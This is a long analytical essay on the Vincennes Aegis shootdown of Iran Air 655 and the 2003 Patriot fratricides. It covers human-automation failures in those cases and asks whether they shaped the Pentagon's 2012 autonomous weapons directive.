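# How the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns shaped US policy and UN principles on autonomous weapons

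## What went wrong with Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003?

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapon systems. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023, and its best-known requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Geneva in 2019, the parties to the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. States also carry out weapons reviews, which check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. The directive doesn't mention Aegis or Patriot, two American air-defence systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft years earlier, so any claim that those accidents shaped it rests on other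 evidence. This section begins with the investigations of the accidents.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The military term for mistakenly killing one's own or allied forces is fratricide.

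### What the systems do, and who fires

Aegis is the US Navy's ship-based radar, display and missile-control system. The official account of the 1988 shootdown is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis detected aircraft at long range, reacted fast, tracked many of them at once, passed the data to other units automatically and combined several kinds of information on its displays. But it could not identify an aircraft's type, which Crowe wrote was still "a matter for human judgment".

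Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. A crew in an engagement control station monitors the radar, and nearby launchers hold the interceptor missiles. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to engage.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In both, the computer tracks and classifies objects. In semi-automatic mode it launches only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. An operator who is distracted, puzzled or slow to act therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

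Hawley calls semi-automatic operation in-the-loop control, because people make all or most of the decisions. Automatic operation is on-the-loop or supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals, watches, and intervenes when something looks wrong. Hawley argues that supervising is the harder job. The supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. He loses touch with the details, so he notices trouble later and takes longer to regain control. If the system has worked well for a long time, he also stops making checks he would otherwise make. Psychologists call this readiness to accept a machine's output automation bias, and Hawley calls the resulting over-reliance automation misuse.

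Aegis offers a similar choice. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the system as capable of high levels of automation, from tracking targets to firing missiles. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer whose captain has set Aegis to need an operator's permission before it engages anything. Montgomery calls that setting standard procedure for a peacetime navy.

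Both systems also depend on identification friend or foe, or IFF. A ground station or ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder in the aircraft answers in one of several numbered modes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, Mode II is military, and Mode IV is the encrypted military mode that US and allied forces relied on in 2003. A valid Mode IV reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weak evidence that it is an enemy, because the equipment may have failed. American ships in the Gulf had also seen Iranian military aircraft use every IFF mode and fly along commercial air routes, so a civil reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civil.

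### Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis recorded the tracks it held and the buttons its operators pressed. Navy analysts in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted this data from the ship's tapes, which let Fogarty compare what the system had displayed with what the crew remembered. The two differed so much that he asked the Navy to send a psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain to help explain why.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war and were both attacking merchant ships. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the US frigate Stark in May 1987, Washington revised its rules of engagement so that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of something unusual over the 4 July weekend. The Fogarty report records that regional orders told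 ships to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was presumed to be an enemy before anyone had looked at its speed or height. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, promised in his endorsement of the report to have that guidance corrected.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the ship closed in and opened fire on them. The airliner took off four minutes into the fight. The table shows the recorded data alongside the crew's actions, with times in GMT.

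| Time | The ship's recorded data | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Flight 655 leaves Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. The radar detects it at 47 nautical miles. | The ship is shooting at Iranian boats. |
| 06:49–06:50 | The airliner climbs normally and sends civil code 6760 on Mode III. | Radio operators begin warnings. One operator sees a brief Mode II reply and announces an F-14. |
| 06:51 | It closes to 28 miles. | Captain Will Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away. The superior agrees and tells him to warn it first. |
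| 06:52 | It passes 20 miles and climbs through 10,000 feet. The ship detects no radar emissions from it. | Rogers holds his fire. |
| 06:53 | At about 15 miles it is still climbing. | An operator starts to report that its altitude is falling. |
| 06:54 | It is at about 13,500 feet, inside its air corridor. | Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship. |

The F-14 label came from a control that did not work the way operators naturally used it. To query an aircraft's transponder, the operator placed a "range gate", a slice of distance from which the equipment accepts replies, over the aircraft's position. He placed it over Bandar Abbas, but the gate did not follow the aircraft, so he had to move it by hand as the airliner came closer. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Crowe and Crist both thought it possible that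 the reply had come from a military aircraft still on the ground. Nobody verified this, but the inquiry did establish that the Airbus was sending only Mode III and that Airbus had never delivered one of these aircraft with Mode II equipment. The operator's identification then went into the computer, although the only sensor reading supporting it was that short reply.

Rogers and his senior officers watched four large flat screens that showed the positions, courses and labels of the tracks, but not their altitudes in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, which did not show whether it was rising or falling. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer who worked on Aegis for its contractor, RCA, in the mid-1970s and had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam. Jaffe had pushed for an indicator of the rate of change in altitude but lost the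 argument after, by his own account, screaming at his boss. Without the indicator, operators had to compare readings taken at different moments and subtract in their heads or on paper during a gun battle.

The officers who reviewed the case could not determine where the reports of a descending aircraft came from, and later writers have proposed more explanations.

Crist blamed stress. The tactical information coordinator called out a falling altitude, although the readout in front of him would have shown a steady climb. Crist took up the medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfillment," in which a man convinced that an F-14 is attacking may reject data that don't fit and perceive data that do. This doesn't easily explain why three other men on watch supported the report, though Crowe doubted that they had reached it independently. The later examinations that Ding cites put more weight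 on information overload and awkward displays than on a shared delusion.

A different explanation concerns track numbers, the labels operators use to refer to a contact. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed the sequence as follows. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the nearby frigate Sides entered it as 4131. Aegis recognised that both numbers referred to one aircraft and automatically kept 4131, without alerting the operators. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, the answer correctly described the Navy aircraft, which was descending, rather than the airliner.

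The reconstruction is an inference, though it would explain how trained people could report a descent without inventing it. Ding presents it as possible and also offers a simpler explanation, that someone mistook the falling range for altitude. The Fogarty report treats 4131 as the airliner's number throughout, and Crowe conceded that the investigators had not reconciled the reports of a descent with the tapes.

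The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one item would have settled the question, since a climbing aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Both were guessing at what Rogers was thinking, and Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many.

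Accounts of the time available differ because they measure from different events. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. Crist put his real decision window at under a minute, starting when the aircraft came within ten miles. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the order to fire. Rogers spent much of his four minutes on the gunboats. He also had a jammed gun, and a hard turn at 30 knots tilted the ship while the men in the combat information center were trying to read their screens.

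There were chances to catch the error. The officer who advised Rogers on the air threat passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own console, which would have shown that the plane was climbing. He told the inquiry that he had trusted men he had worked with and "had no reason to doubt them." One officer in the room suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Commander David Carlson, watching the same track from the Sides, thought the plane had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

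People made the decision at every stage. An operator supplied the F-14 label, several men reported the descent, a superior officer agreed to the plan to engage, and the captain turned a key. Aegis was not in a mode that let it fire these missiles on its own. One weapon on the ship, a close-range gun for shooting down missiles, was in an automatic setting, but the crew had it on "hold fire". The Vincennes case is therefore evidence about how people use an automated system's information under pressure, and it is poor evidence about weapons that fire by themselves. Writers who cite it as a case of a machine choosing a civilian target are mistaken.

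Early public information was also inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first statement described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at between 400 and 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. The ship's situation report to its regional commander had contradicted the tapes in the same way.

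Officials judged that Aegis had performed as designed and that the crew had made mistakes but was not culpable. Crowe called Iran's actions the proximate cause. Crist issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, though Crowe recommended against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that in the end nobody faced disciplinary action. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

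Crowe went some way towards blaming the design. After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room with Carlucci, he recommended more "human engineering" of the displays, a marker on the large screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crist wanted the Navy to test how stress affects crews and to build overload into its battle simulations. Neither man treated these problems as a finding against the system, but Ding does. He counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page report and none to RCA. According to Ding, the Navy wrote its requirements early, reviewed the specification in a meeting of a few hours, and learned what operators needed too late to change much.

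Ding also cites a General Accounting Office report published three weeks after the shootdown but based on earlier interviews, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped it. Its auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could predict the direction, timing and type of the test threats. Such trials test whether the system can hit an incoming missile, but not whether a tired crew can identify a late airliner during a surface battle.

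### Patriot before 2003

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard because an attack would have meant nuclear war, the tolerance for risk was very high, and people could not have kept up. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of ambiguous traffic, where misidentification is much more likely.

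Hawley took part in studies of Patriot up to its fielding in 1984, and he found its automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. He calls the algorithms "brittle" because they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. Operators could also influence an engagement at only a few points without switching the automation off. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

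From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to work through each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode and engaged Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides from misclassified tracks, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, and the Army was pleased with the system.

In 1992 he wrote a paper called "The Human Side of Automation", which applied existing research on people and automation to air defence. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious with the automatic mode, by his account without success. The Army went on to reduce its Patriot crews' experience and training.

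A senior warrant officer on the Army's later investigation told Hawley that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom, the 2003 invasion). The paper was unpublished when Hawley wrote it, and the story of its reception comes from him, who has an interest in having been right. But the official inquiry of 2005 reached much the same diagnosis.

### The three incidents of 2003

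Patriot was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles in Iraq. It had no general role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, put the number of coalition flights at 41,000 in thirty days, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting.

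On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both people aboard. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which the Patriot crew was allowed to engage in self-defence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes, the crew "had about one minute to decide whether to engage". This wording suggests that the crew had a choice, so the shootdown is best understood as the crew accepting a wrong classification. That differs from a launch that nobody meant to order, though writers often conflate the two Patriot shootdowns.

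Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. A crew unaware of the fault has no special reason to question the screen when it occurs. IFF should have provided a second check, but the Defense Science Board concluded that Mode IV had performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many training exercises. Ding adds that pilots already disliked flying near Patriot units because the radars locked on to them so often.

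Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy missile site and fired on it, hitting the equipment but injuring no one. The Patriot launched no missiles, but it provoked the attack by misidentifying a friendly aircraft.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so the computer could keep selecting targets with no launcher available to fire. This apparent safeguard moved the human decision from the firing control to the status of the launchers. The order to ready the launchers, which had been routine, became the last step before a shot.

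About a week after the F-16 incident, a Patriot battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding writes more specifically that when Patriot radars operated near one another and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could generate false ballistic trajectories, which he calls "ghost tracks".

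The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was in charge of the engagement there, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and already had a target in the computer, so the first launcher to become available fired. Hawley infers that the director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

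The missile was a PAC-3, a new interceptor that destroys its target by direct collision and switches on its own radar seeker as it gets close. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the ballistic missile the computer had predicted, and the PAC-3 hit the aircraft, killing the pilot. Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

This episode bears most closely on later rules about autonomous weapons. The weapon launched at a target that its own software had created. The person supervising it had given a command just before, but he had not ordered it to fire or chosen the shot. The Air Force then withdrew all authority to engage from Patriot units, even for self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in the campaign.

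### How many engagements went wrong

The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of real ballistic missiles in 2003, eight of them confirmed successes and one a probable success. The shootdowns of two friendly aircraft bring the total to eleven. Hawley also counts eleven engagements, two of them fratricides, but loosely describes them all as ballistic-missile engagements. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the F/A-18 counts as a ballistic-missile engagement only because of the false track.

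Patriot fired at the wrong target in two of eleven engagements, or about 18 per cent. Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, or 25 per cent, because he includes an F-16 that Patriot did not shoot at.

That percentage is alarming, but it depends on the denominator. Two losses in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board reasoned that with some 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so a fault with a tiny probability on each occasion could still kill someone. Both figures are correct, but a commander needs the percentage to judge how much to believe the system when it reports a target in a sky where friends outnumber enemies by thousands to one. It is also the figure that matters to an operator with a minute to decide.

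### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published an unclassified summary in January 2005. It judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" but also identified shortfalls. It warned that the available data were often insufficient to determine the exact causes of the fratricides.

One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). The task force said it was puzzled that a known weakness in Mode IV had never received enough support to be fixed properly, and it also called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Another problem was the lack of a shared air picture. The task force found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft were far from exchanging and matching their tracks, though people tended to assume they did. A battery could be "very much alone", at times with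 only a weak link to its own battalion.

The finding most relevant to autonomy concerned Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for Iraq. The task force called for more operator involvement and control, which it recognised would require changes to software, displays and training, but it did not call for an end to automation. It expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would make the operator's task even harder.

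Hawley's own assessment began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, sent an email asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory took up the question as the Patriot Vigilance Project. Ding recounts that the project began by studying operators' discipline and alertness, widened to cover twenty years of Patriot's development, and ended with a warning against blaming the crews too much.

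Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively, failing to prepare crews to oversee it, and refusing to see that supervising a nearly autonomous system is a different job from controlling it manually with more help from the computer. Crews practised "rote drills", a phrase he takes from the Army's own board of inquiry, and the Army measured success by whether a soldier completed the procedure and could join the duty roster. People trained this way become brittle in the same sense as the algorithms, since both cope only with cases that someone foresaw. He concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the official description of human control.

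The sharpest disagreement is over the F/A-18 shootdown. The Army's board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them and held widespread but mistaken beliefs about the system's reliability. The board also criticised the training, so its report attributes the shootdown both to the training and to the tactical director's own decisions.

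Ding argues that even experienced crews could have done little, because the IFF failures left them without the time or information to overrule the computer. He traces the problem back to development contracts that put testing with real operators at the end. I think this explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one.

Both may be partly right, because the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns differed. Ding's claim fits the Tornado, where the crew had a wrong classification, no useful IFF reply and a minute to decide. It fits the F/A-18 less well, since a director who was fully aware of the automatic setting could have kept the launchers on standby or changed the mode first.

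### The separate failures

The record contains five kinds of failure, and the evidence for them is uneven.

- Confusion over modes: documented for the F/A-18, where an order to get ready caused a launch. What the director knew at the time is Hawley's inference. Nothing comparable happened with the Vincennes's missiles.
- Displays: it is documented that the large Aegis screens omitted altitude and that Crowe asked for a remedy. That this omission produced the reports of a descent is inferred. The Defense Science Board listed displays among Patriot's shortfalls without giving details.
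- Training: documented for Patriot by the Army's board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley. On the Vincennes the evidence is thinner. The Navy had rated the crew fully ready, though an early deployment had cost them two regional exercises and the man in one key air-defence post had not finished qualifying.
- Untested conditions: documented for the Tornado in an awkward sense, because tests had found the fault and the Army fielded the system anyway. For Aegis, the unrealistic trials are documented and their contribution to the shootdown is inferred.
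- Misplaced trust: documented in both cases, with different objects. Patriot crews believed the computer when it was wrong. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes believed his colleagues when the computer was right.

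## How did these lessons reach the authors of the 2012 directive?

The directive does not name Aegis, Patriot or any accident, so showing that the shootdowns shaped it requires evidence that the armed services drew lessons from them, that those lessons reached the Office of the Secretary of Defense, that the drafters knew about them, and that this knowledge changed what they wrote. Records from the time support the earlier steps, but the later ones depend on inference or on what participants said years afterwards.

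### The Navy after the Vincennes

In 1988, General Crist asked for a study of crews under stress, and the Defense Secretary promised psychological testing. The Navy then set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which examined how warship teams judge ambiguous contacts with little time. Evidence about its effect comes from later interviews. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre quotes Hawley, the Army psychologist, as saying that the Navy "spent a lot of money" learning how to use Aegis without repeating the Vincennes's mistakes. Hawley was not involved in that work, and he was contrasting the Navy with the Army, which he thought had done too little.

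Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive. For the book, he visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, showed him how crews control the system's automation. A ship's officers write their own rules, called doctrine, for the computer. Under one setting, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any threat that meets its parameters unless someone intervenes. Only the captain may activate doctrine or delegate that power, and any delegation must be in writing. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew tests the rules with a hardware switch set to prevent firing, to see whether anything in the area would trigger a launch. In the simulation Scharre watched, sailors using Auto-Special kept a hand on the key to that switch and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched.

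Galluch called the Vincennes accident a "terrible, painful lesson". Scharre attributes the Navy's habits to that accident, the Patriot shootdowns, years of experience and the safety programme that the submarine force began after losing the Thresher in 1963. Both men loosely link the 1988 accident to Navy practice, but neither traces a particular rule to it, such as the captain's sole authority.

The drafters seem to have mostly left the Navy's practice alone. They exempted three kinds of weapon already in wide use from senior review, and Scharre gives Aegis as an example of one kind, defensive weapons under human supervision. He attributes the Vincennes shootdown to human error and thinks more automation might have helped, because a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at an airliner on a commercial route. If he already believed this in 2012, the shootdown gave him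 little reason to restrict autonomy, though it could still have been a reason to make displays clearer.

His retelling also differs from the official one. He writes that an Iranian F-14 took off close to the airliner and then veered away, whereas Crowe and Crist thought only that a military aircraft on the ground might have sent the misleading reply. This makes it less likely that he worked closely from the Fogarty report, at least when he wrote the book.

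### The Patriot findings

The Patriot findings had a more direct route to the Pentagon's civilian offices. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army Research Laboratory team's two main recommendations were that the Army rethink automated air defence so that operators had effective control, and that it reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. The Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot came to similar conclusions.

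By the spring of 2005, the Board had delivered its findings to the Pentagon's leadership. SpaceNews reported that the full report remained classified but that the Board had posted a summary on its website in early March.

Scharre joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2008 and worked on unmanned and autonomous systems there until 2013. He and his colleagues very likely came across Patriot's record. But this is inferred from their access, which is weaker evidence than a memo or meeting note that mentions the case.

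It is harder to show that the drafters had read Hawley's own writing. His 1992 warning was an unpublished paper. *Patriot Wars* appeared in January 2017 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that Scharre had joined after leaving the Pentagon. Hawley thanks Scharre for his help, and Scharre's preface calls the lessons of Patriot vital for understanding the role of people in automated weapons but doesn't mention the directive. Their collaboration came four years after the directive, so it isn't evidence that the drafters had Hawley's findings in 2012.

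The Army may not have pressed the lesson on anyone. Hawley, who called Patriot training a "sham environment", told Scharre that the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, so a commander who makes training harder risks looking worse. An organisation with those incentives has little reason to ask for stricter rules on operator competence when another office circulates a draft policy. How the Army responded in 2012 is unknown.

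### The Board's advice of 2012

The Defense Science Board returned to autonomy just before the directive, with nearly the opposite complaint. According to the terms of reference in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), the new task force, which Murphy and Shields co-chaired, was to look for missed opportunities, new places to apply autonomy more aggressively, and ways to reduce the cost of weapon systems and the number of people stationed abroad.

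The Defense Science Board's task force finished gathering information in October 2011, and its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), went to the under secretary for acquisition on 19 July 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) quoted the report's conclusion that the department was underusing autonomous technology. The Board also stressed that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". Lawfare's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* singled out as unexpected the finding that some people who work with military robots did not believe the machines worked as directed. Others thought autonomy meant a machine doing a person's job, when its purpose was to help the person do it.

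The Board was concerned in 2005 that Patriot crews trusted their computer too much, and in 2012 that operators trusted their robots too little. In both cases, the people using the machine misunderstood what it would do. Understandable controls and realistic testing are a reasonable response to either problem, so the directive's requirements for them don't show which report, if either, influenced it.

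The timing also weakens the case for the 2012 report as a source. It was delivered four months before the directive was signed, which is a short time to write and clear a policy for the whole department, so the drafters had probably done much of their work before the report was finished. Members of the task force may have talked to them earlier, but that is a guess.

### The working group

Most public knowledge of the drafting comes from Scharre. According to TIME, his interest in military robots began in Iraq in 2007, when his Army Ranger unit found a roadside bomb and a small robot came to defuse it instead of a technician in a protective suit. One of the first things he explored at the Pentagon was how robots could keep soldiers farther from danger. The Pentagon also published roadmaps for unmanned systems in 2009 and 2011.

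Scharre worked on policy in general, including weapon safety. His biography for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists work on surveillance programmes, directed-energy weapons, the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review and the 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020) gives his last Pentagon post as special assistant to the under secretary for policy. The under secretary is one of the officials who must approve novel autonomous weapons under the directive. This background suggests that the directive was more a policy office's answer to new technology than a safety office's response to an accident, though Scharre may have had both in mind.

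Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive on 21 November 2012, and it remained the department's policy through the 2023 revision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

In *Army of None*, Scharre compares the directive's rules to traffic lights. Semi-autonomous weapons such as homing munitions get a green light, as do supervised defensive weapons such as Aegis and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming a radar. Anything that uses autonomy in a new way gets a yellow light, and the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The directive prohibits nothing outright.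 In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, Scharre said it lays out a review process without settling the department's overall policy on autonomy.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama, was one of the officials with that power. He had been an Army air defender during the Cold War. He told Scharre that the Hawk missile system, a predecessor of Patriot, had an automatic mode that his unit never used, although he could imagine an attack too fast to counter any other way. Kendall didn't connect this to Patriot's later accidents or to the drafting of the directive. But his case suggests that officials' own experience, as well as reports, could have brought caution about automatic modes to the Pentagon.

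### What Scharre says about the accidents

Scharre, who took part in making the directive, later described it in *Army of None* without mentioning the Vincennes or the Patriot shootdowns. He says its stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which he sums up as minimising "the chances of armed robots running amok". He also mentions its general language on realistic testing and understandable interfaces between people and machines.

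They come three chapters later, in an argument about whether militaries can use autonomous weapons safely. Scharre draws on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that failures are bound to happen eventually in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one part quickly affects another and people have little time to step in. Scharre notes that the two Patriot shootdowns had different causes, and takes this as a sign that the system had other hidden faults that had yet to appear.

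He contrasts Patriot with Aegis. Patriot's designers wrote the rules for its automatic mode years before the war, and the decision in the Tornado case fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. On an Aegis ship, the officers write the rules for their own mission, and only the captain can switch them on. Galluch, who captained an Aegis ship, had eighteen years of experience when he took command.

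If these lessons influenced the drafters, the directive shows little sign of it. It requires training and established procedures, but it doesn't say that the people using a weapon should write its rules, or how senior the person in charge should be. Scharre's sharpest conclusions about Patriot are therefore missing from the policy he helped to write. He may have reached them later, while interviewing people like Hawley and Galluch. Or the group may have thought such details were a matter for the Army and Navy, since a department-wide policy also has to cover torpedoes and drones.

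Scharre comes closest to linking the accidents to the directive when he discusses Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. He writes that the directive's criteria for senior review mostly concern testing, to make sure that weapons behave as intended, and that Tousley had the same concern. In the Patriot chapter, he argues that the shootdowns show the danger of trusting a system too much, and says that this is why Tousley put testing first. Scharre is explaining, in 2018, why testing is a good idea. He doesn't say that the working group discussed Patriot when it wrote the criteria, though a reader could easily conclude that Patriot was the reason for them.

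The same caution applies to everything else he has published on the subject. His paper "Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk" came out in February 2016, more than three years after Carter signed the directive. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, comments on the revised directive paragraph by paragraph and cites Aegis and Patriot as examples of weapons with several modes of operation, but doesn't discuss their accidents. In December 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the 2003 shootdowns were among the few accidents in decades of experience with automated defences. CNAS (2026) has since used them as a warning about losing control of AI. These works show that Patriot became a standard example for Scharre and his colleagues, but not when it did.

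### Other explanations

Concern about armed drones is the strongest alternative explanation for the directive's rules. A remotely piloted aircraft can lose its link to its operator, by accident or because an enemy jams it, and someone has to decide in advance what its weapons may do then. The directive listed "communications degradation" as a cause of failure. It also required that if the link to an unmanned platform fails, semi-autonomous weapons on board must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 1988 and 2003 shootdowns would not have prompted that rule, because the crews were not controlling their weapons through a link to an unmanned vehicle.

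The general phrase "communications degradation" is less decisive. It also covers the situation of the battery that shot down the Tornado. Scharre recounts that the battery's older equipment could not connect to its new battalion's network, which left it with only a radio.

The directive's list of causes of weapon failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, also includes enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. Neither played a part in the shootdowns, so the drafters were plainly thinking beyond them. But cyber security takes up a small share of the document, and worry about hacking doesn't explain why the directive sorts weapons by how much people control them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the policy also excludes cyber weapons.

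The remaining explanation for the directive is that developers did not know what they were allowed to build. In Scharre's paraphrase, developers are free to go ahead if they use autonomy in ways consistent with existing practice. Their uncertainty accounts for the directive's definitions, exempt categories and named approvers better than any accident does. This is still an inference from the document's structure, because Scharre's paraphrase describes what the directive allows and does not establish that developers' confusion prompted it.

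If the drafters aimed for clarity, they only partly achieved it. Scharre told Freedburg (2023), in *DoD’s Clarified AI Policy Flashes ‘Green Light’ for Robotic Weapons*, that the 2012 directive required a review without explaining how to start one. CSIS stresses that, contrary to what many people believed, the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in it.

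The remaining parts of the directive that the accidents may have shaped are the purpose clause and the start of the list of causes, which puts "human error" and "human-machine interaction failures" first. The Patriot order to ready the launchers, which resulted in a missile being fired, was a clear human-machine interaction failure. But the drafters could have written the same list without knowing about Patriot, because researchers had been publishing on people and automation for years before Hawley summarised their work in 1992.

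The exemptions are evidence that Patriot was not the main motive for the policy. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, defending a base against ballistic missiles, fits the category of supervised defensive weapons that need no senior review. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 was supporting the American advance on Baghdad, but it was also in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. If the main aim had been to prevent another such accident, the department would have had good reason to require senior review for new weapons of that kind. But the exemption removes only the extra approval, not the requirements for testing and clear controls, and the department is unlikely to have wanted to make missile defence harder to field. The accidents could therefore still have been one reason for the design rules.

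### Records that would settle it

The most important evidence would be the working group's drafts, the comments on them from the armed services and other offices, and any memorandum that accompanied the final text to Carter. A draft that used the F/A-18 as an example, or an Army comment on Patriot's automatic mode, would document a link that is now only inferred. If the memorandum cited only drones and developers' questions, that would weaken the case that the accidents influenced the directive without eliminating it, because people often leave out of a memo what their colleagues already know.

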